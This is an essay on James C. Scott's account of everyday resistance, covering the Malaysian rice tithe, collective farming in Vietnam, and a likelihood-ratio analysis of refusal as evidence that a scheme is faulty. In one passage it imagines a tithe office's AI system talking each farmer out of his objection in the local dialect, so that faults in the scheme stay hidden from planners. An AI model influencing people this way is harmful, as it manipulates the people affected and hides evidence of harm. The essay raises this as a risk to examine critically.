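# Everyday Resistance as a Warning of Faulty Schemes, and Whether Personalized AI Influence Silences It

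## Imposed schemes, everyday resistance and the question about AI

Everyday resistance is quiet, unorganized and usually disguised refusal. People drag their feet, hide part of a harvest, desert from an army, pilfer, or pretend to obey. The American political scientist James C. Scott introduced the term in the 1980s for the way peasants, slaves and other people with little power have mostly opposed those above them. They often opposed a scheme, meaning a plan that some people make and expect others to live by, such as a new tax, a resettlement programme or a set of work rules. The planner is whoever designs the scheme and has the power to change it. In the historical literature the planner is usually a state, but an employer, a company or a well-meaning AI system can be one too.

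Some historians credit this kind of refusal with exposing bad schemes and helping to undo them. If they are right, it matters what happens once planners can use AI to foresee and answer each person's objection. Schemes might then run more smoothly because planners had improved them or because hardly anyone still refused, and planners might be unable to tell which.

### High modernism and the four conditions for disaster

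In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott explains why so many well-intended projects to improve human life, such as collectivized farming in the Soviet Union, went badly wrong. He attributes the failures partly to what he calls high modernism, the confidence that experts can redesign social life from above by a rational plan. He regards this outlook as a faith whose believers borrowed the prestige of science without the scientist's habit of doubt.

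The Swiss-born architect Le Corbusier is Scott's purest example. His Plan Voisin would have put a new city in the centre of Paris, with separate districts for living and business, and ignored the city's history and its residents' tastes. He calculated the air, heat, light and space that a person needs, allowing fourteen square metres each, or ten if residents cooked and washed clothes communally. The first of his principles of urbanism was "The Plan: Dictator". In *The Radiant City* (1933) he praised plans that calm experts draw up far from the town hall and the complaints of voters, ignoring existing rules and customs. Such a planner would have seen nothing to learn from a resident who found ten square metres too few, because he had already calculated how much space a person needs. Paris never built the Plan Voisin, and Scott suspects that its enormous cost was one reason.

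Plans like this one are harmless while they stay on paper. Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning needed four conditions together. The first is the administrative ordering of nature and society through land registers, population lists, fixed surnames and standard measures, which let officials see a country from an office and rearrange it. Every modern state has these, and welfare depends on them as much as tyranny does. The second is high-modernist ideology. The third is an authoritarian state, willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry out the plan. The fourth is a civil society too weak to resist.

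Scott says that all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster. If he is right, a population that can still resist is enough to prevent the worst, even when a brutal government pursues an ambitious plan. War, revolution and economic collapse tend to remove that ability, and late colonial governments sometimes ruled populations that had already lost it. Where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens, Scott thinks the same high-modernist confidence could spur useful reform. He restates the thesis later in the book, in a passage that *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes, with three elements instead of four, and a society that cannot resist is still one of them.

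In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott argues that the most important barrier to high-modernist schemes is working representative bodies through which a society can openly resist them. He compares these bodies to the free press and elections that, in the economist Amartya Sen's account, prevent famines by giving rulers a reason to care about hunger. The sociologist Stellan Vinthagen reads the book more boldly in the introduction to his *Interview with James C. Scott* (2020), where he says that state schemes fail in large part because subordinated citizens undermine them through everyday resistance.

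Scott's own explanation of the failures starts with what planners leave out. Any working farm, factory or city depends on informal, unwritten practices. In a work-to-rule strike, for example, workers can nearly halt production by following the rulebook to the letter. So people living under a scheme often know something that its designers do not. Their refusal might therefore both stop planners and inform them, but the fourth condition, as Scott states it, concerns only whether they are stopped.

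### What counts as everyday resistance

Scott's *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), an essay mainly about peasants, gives the fullest short definition. It defines lower-class resistance as any act by which members of a class intend to reduce or deny the claims that higher classes make on them, such as rents, taxes and deference, or to advance their own claims, for example to land, work or charity. An act with that intent is still resistance if it fails or backfires. It need not be collective, and it can be non-material, such as malicious gossip about a landlord.

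Resistance counts as "everyday" because of how people carry it out. Scott's examples include foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, smuggling, poaching, sabotage and false compliance (appearing to obey while not doing what was ordered). People use these methods when their opponent has more force and controls the law, and they usually hide the act, their identity, or both. They have no leaders and hold no meetings, but they depend on each other. A slave who steals food needs other slaves to keep quiet, and a poacher needs neighbours who will not testify. With enough of this silent cooperation, small acts leave an army with too few conscripts to fight or a tax uncollected.

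The definition does not require the resisters to be right. Scott notes that landowners facing a land reform behave in much the same way, dispersing their titles, bribing officials and changing their crops. In each case, a weaker party dodges the claims of a stronger one.

Scott is also ambivalent about how much everyday resistance achieves. In the preface to *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he writes that thousands of small evasions may leave a capital's policies in a "shambles". But in another passage, quoted in Cochrane's *Revisiting Scott's (1985) Weapons of the Weak*, he warns against romanticizing these weapons, since they are unlikely to do more than marginally affect the exploitation that peasants face. The two statements are compatible, because people can wreck a policy without becoming much better off. But anyone who cites Scott for the power of quiet refusal should also consider his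 warning about its limits.

### The Malaysian tithe

*Weapons of the Weak* is based on fieldwork Scott did between 1978 and 1980 in Kedah, a rice-growing state in north-western Malaysia. He lived in a village of seventy households, which he gave the pseudonym Sedaka. The villagers owed the *zakat*, an Islamic tithe of one tenth of the gross rice harvest, payable in grain and meant for charity and education.

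*Collecting, Resisting, and Paying Corporatised Zakat in Contemporary Malaysia* describes how Malaysian Muslims had long paid the tithe, often by handing it directly to the poor or giving it to the imam of the local mosque to distribute. In Kedah it stayed local and voluntary until 1960, when the provincial authorities centralized it and required farmers to register their acreage and yields with a tithe agent, the *amil*. This scheme was modest compared with the rebuilding of Paris, but it relied on an official register, the first of Scott's four conditions.

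Opposition in the villages was so unanimous that Scott had little trouble learning how people evaded the new tithe. They had four methods:

- Some cultivators, especially smallholders and tenants, refused to register their land with the agent at all.
- Others registered but understated their acreage, their crop or both.
- Bolder ones then delivered less rice than even their false declarations called for.
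- The rice that farmers did hand over was the worst they had. It was damp or sprouting, or they had mixed it with straw and stones, so that a sack yielded far less milled grain than its weight suggested.

In a local sample that Scott considered probably representative, deliveries averaged less than one fifth of the legal tenth, or under two percent of the harvest.

Scott records no tithe riots, demonstrations, petitions or violent confrontations. He explains that the villagers were already getting what they wanted through quiet methods, at very little risk. They dismantled the tithe in practice, though it still existed in name. The authorities had no organization to ban and no ringleaders to arrest, and someone would have had to compare actual yields with tithe receipts to detect the evasion.

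The people best placed to make that comparison, or to speak for the villagers, had reasons not to. The notes to Scott's article *Resistance without Protest and without Organization* (1987) describe the agent as the local strongman of the ruling party. Many villagers suspected him of keeping some of the grain, and Scott suggests they may have had an unspoken bargain in which they did not denounce him and he did not press them. The main opposition party did not speak for the villagers either, because it wanted to take over the tithe office rather than abolish or decentralize it. The religious courts charged only two villagers with non-payment in two decades, and both belonged to the opposition.

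According to the 1989 essay, the government tolerated the evasion because the ruling party was competing for rural Muslim votes. Officials could have extracted more rice by prosecuting thousands of people and hiring more staff, but the party judged that this would do it too much political damage. Scott remembered the politics differently in the 2017 interview with Vinthagen, describing the elections as fake ones that nobody expected the ruling party to lose. A party that is sure of winning may still not want to anger its own supporters, so a weaker form of the explanation could still hold. Scott adds that evasion, once customary, shapes what people regard as permissible, which makes later enforcement even harder.

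In private, the villagers said the tithe was unfair because it fell on rice growers and missed landlords who did not farm, growers of other crops, businessmen and officials. They also complained of irregular weighing and crediting at collection. They objected most to where the rice went, since not one sack had ever come back to the village to relieve the poor. The official accounts give this complaint some support. In 1970, payments to the agents and the central office took 22 percent of the proceeds, not counting any grain that vanished along the way. The villagers also had a religious objection, that compulsory collection turns alms from a voluntary gift into a tax.

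Scott argues that the resistance was more than an excuse for keeping the rice, because most villagers went on voluntarily giving a private tithe to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest labourers. They gave grain readily enough when they trusted where it was going. This is good evidence, though his own notes weaken it a little. Larger farmers' gifts to harvest workers also helped to secure labour at the busiest time of year, and those gifts declined steadily once combine harvesters arrived in 1976. Hardship played a part too, as farmers' costs had risen while the price of rice stood still, and after a water shortage cancelled the irrigated season of 1978 they were more reluctant to give up grain in 1979. Fairness, self-interest and need all gave villagers reasons to withhold grain, and how far an outsider can separate these motives is a question for the next section.

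Kedah still has a tithe on rice and still has trouble collecting it. In 2022 the state's chief minister, Sanusi Md Nor, compared the tithe owed with the tithe paid, a comparison that would have exposed the evasion in Scott's day. *Kedah padi farmers paid only 10% of tithe due, says MB* (Free Malaysia Today, 2022) reports that by the tithe board's calculation, farmers owed 51.5 million ringgit for the previous year, but the board received 5.3 million. The minister attributed the gap to a loophole in payment and low awareness of the religious duty. *Pendekatan Baharu Kutipan Zakat di Negeri Kedah* (Osman, Md Hussian and colleagues, 2022), a study of tithe collection in the state, gives a reason closer to the one Scott heard, that some Muslims are reluctant to pay the institution and prefer to give directly to recipients they choose. Neither source shows that today's farmers evade the tithe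 for the same reasons as the villagers of 1979, but the episode does show that an official can accurately measure how much farmers withhold and still have to guess why.

### Protest, leaving and civil disobedience

Open protest can have the same goal as everyday resistance. Scott pairs squatters who gradually move onto an estate at night with a crowd that invades it by day, desertion with mutiny, and thefts from a granary with an attack on it. Quiet resistance seeks a practical gain, while open protest seeks a recognized right. Scott thinks the choice between them is often a matter of tactical prudence, since an open challenge invites an armed response. The difference matters a great deal to the planner, because protesters state a demand. A black armband or a hunger strike fails unless people notice it, but farmers who deliver wet rice have stated no demand and can always blame the weather.

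Leaving removes a person from the scheme. Vinthagen summarizes Scott's later work on Southeast Asia, where people fled into the hills over several centuries to escape taxes, slavery, conscription and epidemics. Leaving overlaps with everyday resistance, because Scott counts desertion and flight among its forms. But someone who leaves for good gives up whatever the scheme offers and drops out of its records, whereas the tithe evaders of Sedaka stayed on their land and kept farming.

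Civil disobedience is a public breach of a law to change that law or some policy, usually by people who accept the penalty. People who practice it want the authorities to know who broke the law and why, while everyday resisters want to hide both. Scott likens most everyday resisters to opponents of a law who find it more convenient to evade it, or to bribe their way around it, than to get it changed. In his account, it is mostly the literate middle class and the intelligentsia who campaign publicly to change laws. Peasants typically find the state and its laws remote and arbitrary, and they have little reason to expect to be heard.

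### The argument about AI

In Scott's account, high modernists believed that planners had to teach people who rejected a plan to see its benefits, or else sweep them aside. Sweeping people aside takes soldiers, courts and camps, and it is hard to hide. Education was slow and gave everyone much the same lesson. AI might make education easy and tailor it to each listener.

Suppose the Kedah tithe office of 1979 had had an AI system that could talk with every farmer in the local dialect. The system would remind a devout man of his duty to God, give a tenant short of rice a later delivery date, and tell a nervous neighbour that others in the village had begun to pay. Deliveries would climb to nine tenths of what the law required. The tithe agent would still weigh the rice as irregularly as before, the businessmen would still owe nothing, and no rice would come back for the poor. But an official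 who compared yields with receipts would find almost no gap to explain. On the other hand, the farmers would have told the system exactly what they thought was wrong with the tithe, and the office could have read their complaints in more detail than it could ever get from a delivery of damp rice.

Scott makes no argument about AI in his works on the tithe or high modernism, so the argument examined here extends his account. It has five premises, each tested below.

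1. Refusal carries information about faults. People under a scheme notice where it fails them and comply less when it does. If so, refusal is an error signal, an observable event that is more likely if a scheme is faulty than if it is sound. Much depends on how often people also refuse sound schemes, for instance because they hope to enjoy the benefits while others bear the cost.

2. That information, or the cost of refusal, has led planners to correct schemes. The cost is called leverage here: refusal can become so expensive that a planner has to give way, whether or not the planner learns anything about what was wrong.

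3. AI can end objections person by person. The means is personalized influence, which changes what someone believes or does by methods fitted to that person. Experiments on AI persuasion bear directly on this premise.

4. Ending objections in this way leaves the fault in place and unseen. To defuse an objection is to end it without changing the scheme that prompted it. After enough defusing, the planner sees only the remaining refusal, the noncompliance still visible once the influence has done its work, and may take a low figure for a sign that the scheme is sound.

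5. No other channel makes up for the loss. Elections, courts, newspapers and surveys might all carry the same complaints. So might the persuasion record, the AI system's own stored account of who objected, why, and what it took to change their minds.

If all five premises hold, faulty schemes will last longer and do more damage than they would if nobody had persuaded people to accept them. Well-meaning planners would face the same problem, since a benevolent tithe office would see the same receipts. The fifth premise depends heavily on which of the two reasons in the second mattered more. If planners corrected their schemes mainly because refusal informed them, an honest and complete record of the persuasion could inform them better than evasion did. But if they acted mainly because refusal hurt them, they could read every complaint in that record and still have no pressing reason to act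 on it.

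## When refusal is evidence that a scheme is wrong

People refuse bad schemes, but they also refuse good ones that require money or effort from them. The argument's first premise is that refusal is still evidence of faults in a scheme. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people would have refused a sound scheme.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio. Here it is the probability of seeing a given amount of refusal if the scheme is faulty, divided by the probability of seeing the same amount if it is sound. Refusal is an error signal when the ratio is above 1 and is no evidence either way when it is exactly 1. When the ratio is below 1, refusal is evidence that the scheme is sound. For example, a merchant with crooked scales who obstructs an inspection gives officials some reason to think inspections work.

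Suppose an agriculture ministry tells households to plant a new variety of rice. It knows from earlier campaigns that about 10% of households refuse a sound variety and about 30% refuse a faulty one. It initially thinks the new variety is equally likely to be sound or faulty. An official visits 20 households and finds that 6 have refused.

Each refusal is three times as likely under a faulty scheme, so it triples the odds of a fault. Each household that complied is a little more likely under a sound scheme (90% against 70%), so it multiplies the odds by 7/9. Together they give

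3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴ ≈ 22.

Odds that began at 1 to 1 are now about 22 to 1, and the probability of a fault has risen from 50% to about 96%. Fourteen of the twenty households planted the rice, and the ministry should still be nearly sure that something is wrong with it. Other counts would have led it elsewhere:

| Refusals among 20 households | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | under 1% |
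| 2 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 59% |
| 6 | 22 | 96% |

The result depends on the ministry's assumptions. If only one variety in ten had turned out faulty in the past, the same 6 refusals would raise the probability of a fault to about 71%. The calculation also assumes that households decide separately, which villagers seldom do. If they decided in pairs, the official would have seen only 3 refusals in 10 decisions, and the original calculation would give 82%. Scott's evaders shared techniques and covered for each other, so a thousand of them are weaker evidence than a thousand strangers who refused without talking to each other. A ministry that has never run such a campaign would also have to guess the 10% and 30% refusal rates.

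Some faults produce no refusal. In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) retells Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 complaint that Soviet sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. The planning offices judged success by the amount of raw material used, so the easiest way to succeed was to make everything larger. Workers complied with the plan and were rewarded for making oversized goods. Low refusal is good evidence that a scheme is sound only where the people who could refuse would also feel the effects of its faults.

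### Three standards of error

A scheme can be faulty in three senses. It can fail to achieve the planner's own aim, as when the new rice yields less grain than the old. It can harm the people who live under it, by their own informed judgment. Or it can be unjust, because it burdens the wrong people or gives them no say.

Three households might refuse the same new rice for reasons that involve different standards for judging the scheme. One farms low ground, where the rice rots, so its refusal is evidence that the scheme fails at the ministry's own aim of growing more grain. Another gets plenty of grain but too little straw to feed its buffalo. Its refusal is evidence that the scheme does harm, though not that it fails at the ministry's aim. The third rents its land, and its landlord will take the whole of the extra harvest as rent. The rice grows well and the tenants are no worse off, but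 they object to working harder for someone else's gain. Measuring yields can't settle their complaint, because it is about justice.

The word "informed" matters in the second standard. If a false rumour spreads that the new rice causes illness, many households will refuse it without having found a fault. Their refusal is evidence about the rumour, and perhaps about how little they trust the ministry.

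Different standards for judging a scheme can give very different results, as when landowners evade a land reform. By their own informed judgment the reform harms them, and they are right. Their evasion may also make the reform fail by the planner's own aim, since the land stays where it was. Yet someone who thinks the old distribution of land was unjust will not take the evasion as evidence that the reform is unjust too. Refusal to pay a tax is likewise part of the tax's failure to raise money, as well as evidence of it.

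Poaching is harder to judge. Scott thinks it was almost certainly the most common crime in England between about 1650 and 1850. Rural people took game, firewood, turf and grazing that they had long regarded as theirs by custom. Property law had changed much more than their behaviour. The amount of poaching is good evidence that the new law deprived them of food and fuel. It is also evidence that they thought the law unjust, which is some reason to examine whether it was, but it doesn't settle who had the right to these things.

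A planner therefore needs a separate likelihood ratio for each standard. Six refusals out of twenty might make it nearly certain that a scheme hurts people without changing the probability that it meets the planner's target.

### Free-riding, hidden motives and disguise

The most common objection is that refusers are free-riding, which means enjoying the benefits of a scheme while others bear its burdens. Suppose the new rice resists a pest that spreads from field to field. A household can keep growing the old rice, which it prefers to eat, and rely on its neighbours' resistant crops to keep the pest away. If enough households do this, refusal of a sound variety might rise from 10% to 25%, while refusal of a faulty one stays at 30%. The same 6 refusals in 20 would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and would raise the ministry's probability that the variety is faulty from 50% to only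 53%.

Scott does not deny that resisters serve themselves. In his view, conflict between classes is mainly a struggle over grain, work and taxes, so an act can count as resistance even if the resister gains materially from it. The abstract of *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice* lists among his main contributions the claim that principled motives do not matter much. But an act can be resistance by Scott's definition without being evidence against the scheme.

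His observation that the tithe evaders kept giving grain privately is more useful here because it shows how the same people behaved when the suspected fault was present and when it was absent. The ministry could run a similar check by asking whether the households that refuse this rice accepted earlier varieties.

Neighbours' behaviour can also help show whether people who refuse are free-riding. A free-rider lives off other people's compliance, which gives them a reason to report him. If a whole village protects people who refuse, as poachers' neighbours did, the refusers are probably not living at the village's expense. Scott does not count a poor peasant who steals from another poor peasant's field as a resister. But a village may also protect people who live at the expense of others further away, such as poor people in another district whom a tax would have fed.

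Refusal also varies with how safe it is. Scott describes how poaching increases when gamekeepers have punished it less for a few months, or when a crop failure or a rise in the price of meat makes people bolder. He quotes Balzac on the Tonsards, a fictional family who began by mixing a few green boughs with the dead wood they gathered and within twenty years were living almost entirely by theft. Such increases don't show that the game laws had got worse. Fear reduces refusal, and a sufficiently brutal government can eliminate open refusal of a terrible scheme. Comparisons between places are most informative when enforcement and harvests are alike and only the scheme differs.

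Outsiders often cannot tell why people refuse, since people who could be punished for their reasons keep them quiet. Scott accepts this, and would look instead for an established pattern of evasion, a popular culture that treats it as just, and a relation of power that rules out most other methods. Where all three are present, he thinks the behaviour is almost certainly resistance. This seems a reasonable test of whether people are resisting, but it helps less in judging the scheme, because by Scott's own account peasant folklore celebrates evading outside claims in general. A village brought up on stories of clever tax-dodgers may dodge a fair tax as readily as an unfair one, which would push the likelihood ratio towards 1.

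Disguise creates a different problem, because the planner may not see the refusal. Suppose half of the households that reject the new rice plant a strip of it beside the road and grow the old rice behind. The planner would then see only 3 of the 6 refusals in the example. If he assumed that nobody was hiding a refusal, he would put the probability of a fault at 27%. If he knew that half of all refusers hide, he would expect to see refusal in 5% of households under a sound scheme and 15% under a faulty one, and he would put the probability at about 80% from the same 3 refusals. Disguise therefore weakens the evidence, but it misleads the planner most when he does not know how common it is.

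Scott points out that people can hide their identity without hiding their complaint. In the Captain Swing disturbances of the 1830s, English farm labourers came at night in disguise and demanded the destruction of threshing machines. Their employers knew what they wanted but not who they were. In trickster tales, everyone knows the storyteller, but the storyteller can deny the meaning. Most tax evaders and deserters hide both their identity and their complaint. Their conduct can still be evidence, but someone has to look for it.

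Scott lists the traces of resistance that a historian might look for, including falling grain deliveries, mysterious losses of livestock and unfilled conscription quotas. These traces reveal changes in resistance better than they reveal steady resistance. Officials also have a reason to keep quiet about evasion, since publicizing it would mean admitting that their policy is unpopular and their authority weak. A senior planner may therefore depend on reports that subordinates are reluctant to write.

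Some critics think Scott finds too much resistance. Lahusen describes *Weapons of the Weak* as a plea to broaden the usual meaning of "resistance". According to a reader's comment on the online essay *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that Scott reads too much resistance into peasants' everyday acts and neglects their resignation. Scott says the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese have a different complaint, that such acts are trivial ways of coping, outside politics or at best a stage before it. He replies that open defiance could get people killed, so a scholar who counts only open defiance may just be measuring repression.

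Scott's reply is a good reason to take small acts seriously, but not to treat every one as a judgment on a scheme. If every theft, late delivery and sullen answer counts as refusal, refusal will be common under sound schemes too and will hardly distinguish them from faulty ones. Refusals concentrated where the suspected fault occurs, such as on low ground where the rice rots, are much better evidence than a large total.

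### Signal and leverage

Leverage, the loss that refusal imposes on a planner, need not match the strength of the signal. In the rice example, the ministry loses a few sacks of seed to the 6 households, but their refusal should change its mind. A general who already knows that his soldiers hate the war learns little from the next thousand desertions, even though they may lose him the battle.

The information and the leverage that refusal provides also depend on different conditions. A planner can learn a lot from a small sample if they know how many refusals to expect from a sound scheme. Leverage usually requires many people to refuse, or a few whom the planner cannot replace. Disguising refusal weakens the signal but leaves much of the leverage intact, because desertion leaves an army short of men even if nobody knows why they left. Leverage works on planners who do not care about the people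 under the scheme, whereas information helps only if the planner wants to act on it.

How much power people have to stop a scheme doesn't show whether the scheme is wrong. Influential landowners can make a just land reform too difficult to pursue, and poor tenants may be unable to stop a scheme that ruins them. So when a planner gives way, we shouldn't infer that the refusers were right or that the planner has understood them.

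Scott's remarks on Soviet collective farms in the late 1980s illustrate the gap. Farm workers shirked, hid what they produced and put their effort into private plots. Scott compares this to a daily vote on the state's confiscation of their labour. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev saw the result as production statistics from a chronically weak sector. Those figures showed that the farms were failing to meet the state's own aim, but bad seed or bad weather could also cause a low harvest. Scott thought such non-cooperation could show the state what would not win the workers' effort, but could not by itself force the state to reorganize farming on fairer terms.

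### Hayek on what planners cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known explanation of why people under a plan know things that its makers do not. He granted that a committee of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge available, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. A farmer who knows which corner of a field floods in October has the same kind of knowledge.

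Hayek argues that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics. Statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and the decision may depend on those details. A refusal rate also hides such details. If all 6 refusing households farm low ground, the rice is wrong for low ground and perhaps excellent everywhere else, but a ministry that sees only the 30% figure may withdraw it from everyone.

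He wants to leave the decision to the "man on the spot" rather than have planners listen harder. That person can learn from prices what he needs to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economize on it. The price does not show whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for the metal, but they do not need to know.

A refusal rate, like a price, reduces many private judgments to one number. But someone who uses tin can respond to a higher price just by using less, while a planner who wants to repair a scheme has to know what is wrong with it. Hayek's argument therefore supports the claim that refusers often know something, but casts doubt on how much a planner can learn by counting them. It also suggests that the household that quietly plants its old rice has already put its knowledge to good use, even if the ministry never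 finds out.

### Popper on ignoring complaints

The philosopher Karl Popper considered what happens to complaints when a plan is very large. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts utopian engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time to try to remove the worst evils.

Popper, quoted by Alexander, writes that rebuilding a society "must cause considerable inconvenience to many", and for a long time. The utopian planner therefore expects complaints even if the blueprint is right. To get anything built he has to ignore many of them, and Popper argues that in suppressing unreasonable objections he will also suppress reasonable criticism.

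The utopian planner believes the likelihood ratio is close to one, meaning that refusal would be about as common under a sound plan as under a faulty one. This belief has some basis, because demolishing a district upsets its residents whether or not the new one is better. But he cannot check it, because he has never built such a society and does not know how much complaint a good one would provoke. Punishing people who complain would also prevent him from finding out.

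Popper adds that sacrifices for a blueprint tend to make people dogmatically attached to it, and that powerful interests come to depend on its success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes two further dangers. Planners who find that people do not fit the new society start to mould people to fit it. Planners who think they know where history is going come to see suffering as a necessary part of getting there, so even visible misery no longer counts against the plan.

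Piecemeal reform makes refusal easier to interpret. If a government changes only one tax, it can compare evasion before and after the change, or between a district with the new tax and one without it. It can also reverse the change without too much disruption. Popper hoped that politicians who worked this way might begin to look for their own mistakes instead of explaining them away.

Alexander agrees that nobody has the knowledge to rebuild a society, and cites the long failure of Soviet planning as evidence. But he argues that Popper offers a false choice. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another better or worse, and a reformer who takes them one at a time can get stuck. He compares this to standing on top of a low hill near a higher peak, where every small step leads down. A planner who retreats at every complaint can get stuck in the same way. People may be right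 that each change alone makes them worse off, but still be wrong to reject the whole set. A planner who wants to ignore them could also use this as an excuse, so it seems fair to ask him for some evidence that the whole set would make them better off.

### Dewey, Anderson and the firewood case

Popper worried about planners who silence complaint, while the American philosopher John Dewey thought that even well-meaning experts would go wrong if they never heard any. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey answered the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wanted to leave more to responsible administrators. He granted that a shoemaker may be the best judge of how to mend a shoe, but said the wearer knows that it pinches and where. According to Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, Dewey argues that rule by experts defeats itself, because once experts become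 a class apart, they are "shut off from knowledge of the needs which they are supposed to serve".

Festenstein notes that this argument can persuade only an administrator who wants to serve those needs. Other administrators would need a different reason to listen, and leverage can give them one.

Dewey also thought that privilege distorts judgment, and that privileged people tend to blame the misery of others on a lack of thrift or effort. A planner who thinks this way will take refusal for laziness and so assume that these people would refuse any scheme. He could then receive accurate reports of every refusal and still not learn whether his own scheme is at fault.

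Scholars disagree about how much of an argument Dewey gives that democracies know more. Festenstein reports that Robert Westbrook and Cheryl Misak, two leading authorities on Dewey, find a general outlook and some hopeful assertions in his work but no real argument. Festenstein thinks one can be assembled from remarks scattered through Dewey's books. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson built an influential version of the argument in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). Anderson compares democracy to an experiment in which people with different experiences pool what they know, try a policy and learn from its results, including through elections and protests. For the same reason, Anderson values dissent that continues after a decision and is wary of aiming at consensus.

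Anderson's main example comes from South Asia, where the economist Bina Agarwal studied village groups that manage local forests. The groups restricted what people could take so that the trees could recover. Men dominated the groups, although women gathered most of the firewood and so knew more about what households needed from the forest. Under the new rules, a trip for firewood that had taken one or two hours took four or five. Women defied the rules, and in some places this led to changes in the forest patrols.

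The case against the rules is strong by the standard of informed harm. About three extra hours for each load of fuel is a heavy burden, and the women who walked the distance were well placed to judge it. The rules also look unjust, since the people who bore most of this burden had little part in making them. It is less clear whether the rules failed by the groups' own aim. A closed forest may grow back very well while the women walk further, but rules that drive people to cut wood illegally put that aim at risk too.

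The defiance alone would have been ambiguous, because some people would probably break even a well-designed closure. Everyone in a village gains if the forest recovers, and one person's bundle of sticks does little harm. A patrol that caught a woman with firewood could not tell from the bundle whether she was free-riding or had no reasonable alternative. The length of the trips is much better evidence, and anyone could have learned it by asking her. Anderson concludes that the groups weakened their ability to solve problems by keeping women out of the discussion.

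It is also unclear why the patrols changed. The men may have come to see that the rules were too harsh, or they may have grown tired of catching the same women. In either case, changing the patrols does not by itself shorten the walk or open the forest.

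## Whether resistance corrected earlier schemes

Collective farming is the largest test of the argument's second premise, that refusal has led planners to correct their schemes. In the twentieth century, communist governments made hundreds of millions of farmers pool their land and work it together. Few could safely strike or vote against the scheme, so most who resisted did so quietly. Several governments later gave up collective farming. Planners might have learned from the farmers' refusal that the scheme was faulty, or the refusal might only have made the scheme too hard to sustain. Comparing what the planners knew with when they acted helps to distinguish these explanations.

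### Vietnam's collective farms

The Vietnamese Communist Party began organizing cooperatives in the north in the late 1950s. Farmers worked in brigades and earned workpoints, which entitled them to a share of the harvest left after the cooperative had paid its costs and met the state's quota. According to *No Responsibility and No Rice* (Raymond, 2008), brigade leaders had orders to award points for the difficulty and quality of each job, but they could not judge the work of hundreds of people. They soon awarded points for time alone, so a farmer who weeded carelessly earned as much as one who weeded well.

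The party also set aside 5% of a cooperative's land for households to farm as small private plots. The state officially allotted these plots no supplies, yet they often yielded two or three times as much per hectare as the collective fields. From the early 1960s to the early 1970s, northern farmers earned between 60% and 75% of their income from these plots.

The best-known case that villagers brought down collective farming in Vietnam is the political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet's *The Power of Everyday Politics* (2005), which draws on the national archives and on research in villages of the Red River Delta. Kerkvliet argues that people acting alone or in small, unorganized groups undermined the collective farms and frustrated every official attempt to repair them. They did as little collective work as they could for as many work points as they could get, and took the cooperative's tools,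 fertilizer and produce for their own use. In his account, villagers began to dismantle collective farming themselves, and national policy followed.

Raymond's history shows how the party responded at each stage:

| Period | What officials could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s and early 1970s | Some cooperatives illegally let households farm collective land in return for a quota of crops | Usually ended the arrangements as soon as they found them |
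| 1974 | Rice output per person in the north had been falling since the early 1960s | Ordered cooperatives to merge into larger ones |
| 1979–81 | State grain purchases in the Mekong Delta had fallen from 950,000 tons in 1976 to 398,000 in 1979, and food was scarce in the north | Issued Directive 100, which let households plant, tend and harvest contracted land |
| 1987–88 | Farmers were abandoning fields, the harvest had shrunk, and severe hunger threatened more than 3.5 million people | Issued Resolution 10, which ended compulsory collective labour |

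The private plots amounted to an experiment in every village, because the same farmers worked both them and the collective fields, on much the same soil. The results were available in the 1960s, but in 1974 the party's general secretary, Le Duan, still said that small family farms could not meet the country's needs. One farmer told Raymond in 1996 that the upper levels of the state had known nothing about agriculture. The state had figures showing which fields yielded more, but for about twenty years they did not change the policy. The party made concessions in 1981 and again in 1988, both times when the state was running short of grain, which suggests that the timing depended on the farmers' leverage.

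Information had more to do with which policies the party adopted. The contracts it legalized in 1981 were similar to the illegal ones of the 1960s. *Vietnam's Post-1975 Agrarian Reforms* (Dang 2018) reports that by September 1987 more than 70% of collectives had replaced the official contract system with some other arrangement, seven months before Resolution 10 endorsed what they were doing. The party could have learned from a falling harvest only that something was wrong, but these villages had also tried out a replacement.

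Leadership change, an obvious rival explanation, can't explain Directive 100, which the party issued while Le Duan was still in charge. It may well have helped to bring about Resolution 10. Le Duan died in July 1986, and that December his successors announced market reforms, encouraged by Mikhail Gorbachev's changes in the Soviet Union. But Kerkvliet denies that the party ended collective farming for ideological reasons. He also stresses that it collapsed "without social upheaval, without violence, without a change in government", in a passage quoted in The Filipino Chronicle's *BOOK REVIEW*. Dang adds that collective farming had plainly failed well before the Soviet Union fell.

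Other causes are harder to separate from resistance. Typhoons destroyed crops, and trade with China stopped after Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978. When the state introduced compulsory grain sales in the south in 1978 and 1979, the free-market price was eight times the official one, so farmers sold their grain privately, distilled it or fed it to pigs. This was both a response to incentives and a refusal to comply, and the low official price was the fault in the scheme that prompted it.

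Dang partly blames local officials for the failure of the collective farms. He studied one province in the Mekong Delta and one on the central coast, interviewing more than a hundred villagers in each. Some officials bent the rules to protect their neighbours, but others embezzled fertilizer, took land meant for the poor and ran up large debts to the collectives. These abuses hurt villagers and helped ruin the farms. Kerkvliet's thesis still holds in a weaker form, with villagers' resistance as one large cause of the failure among several.

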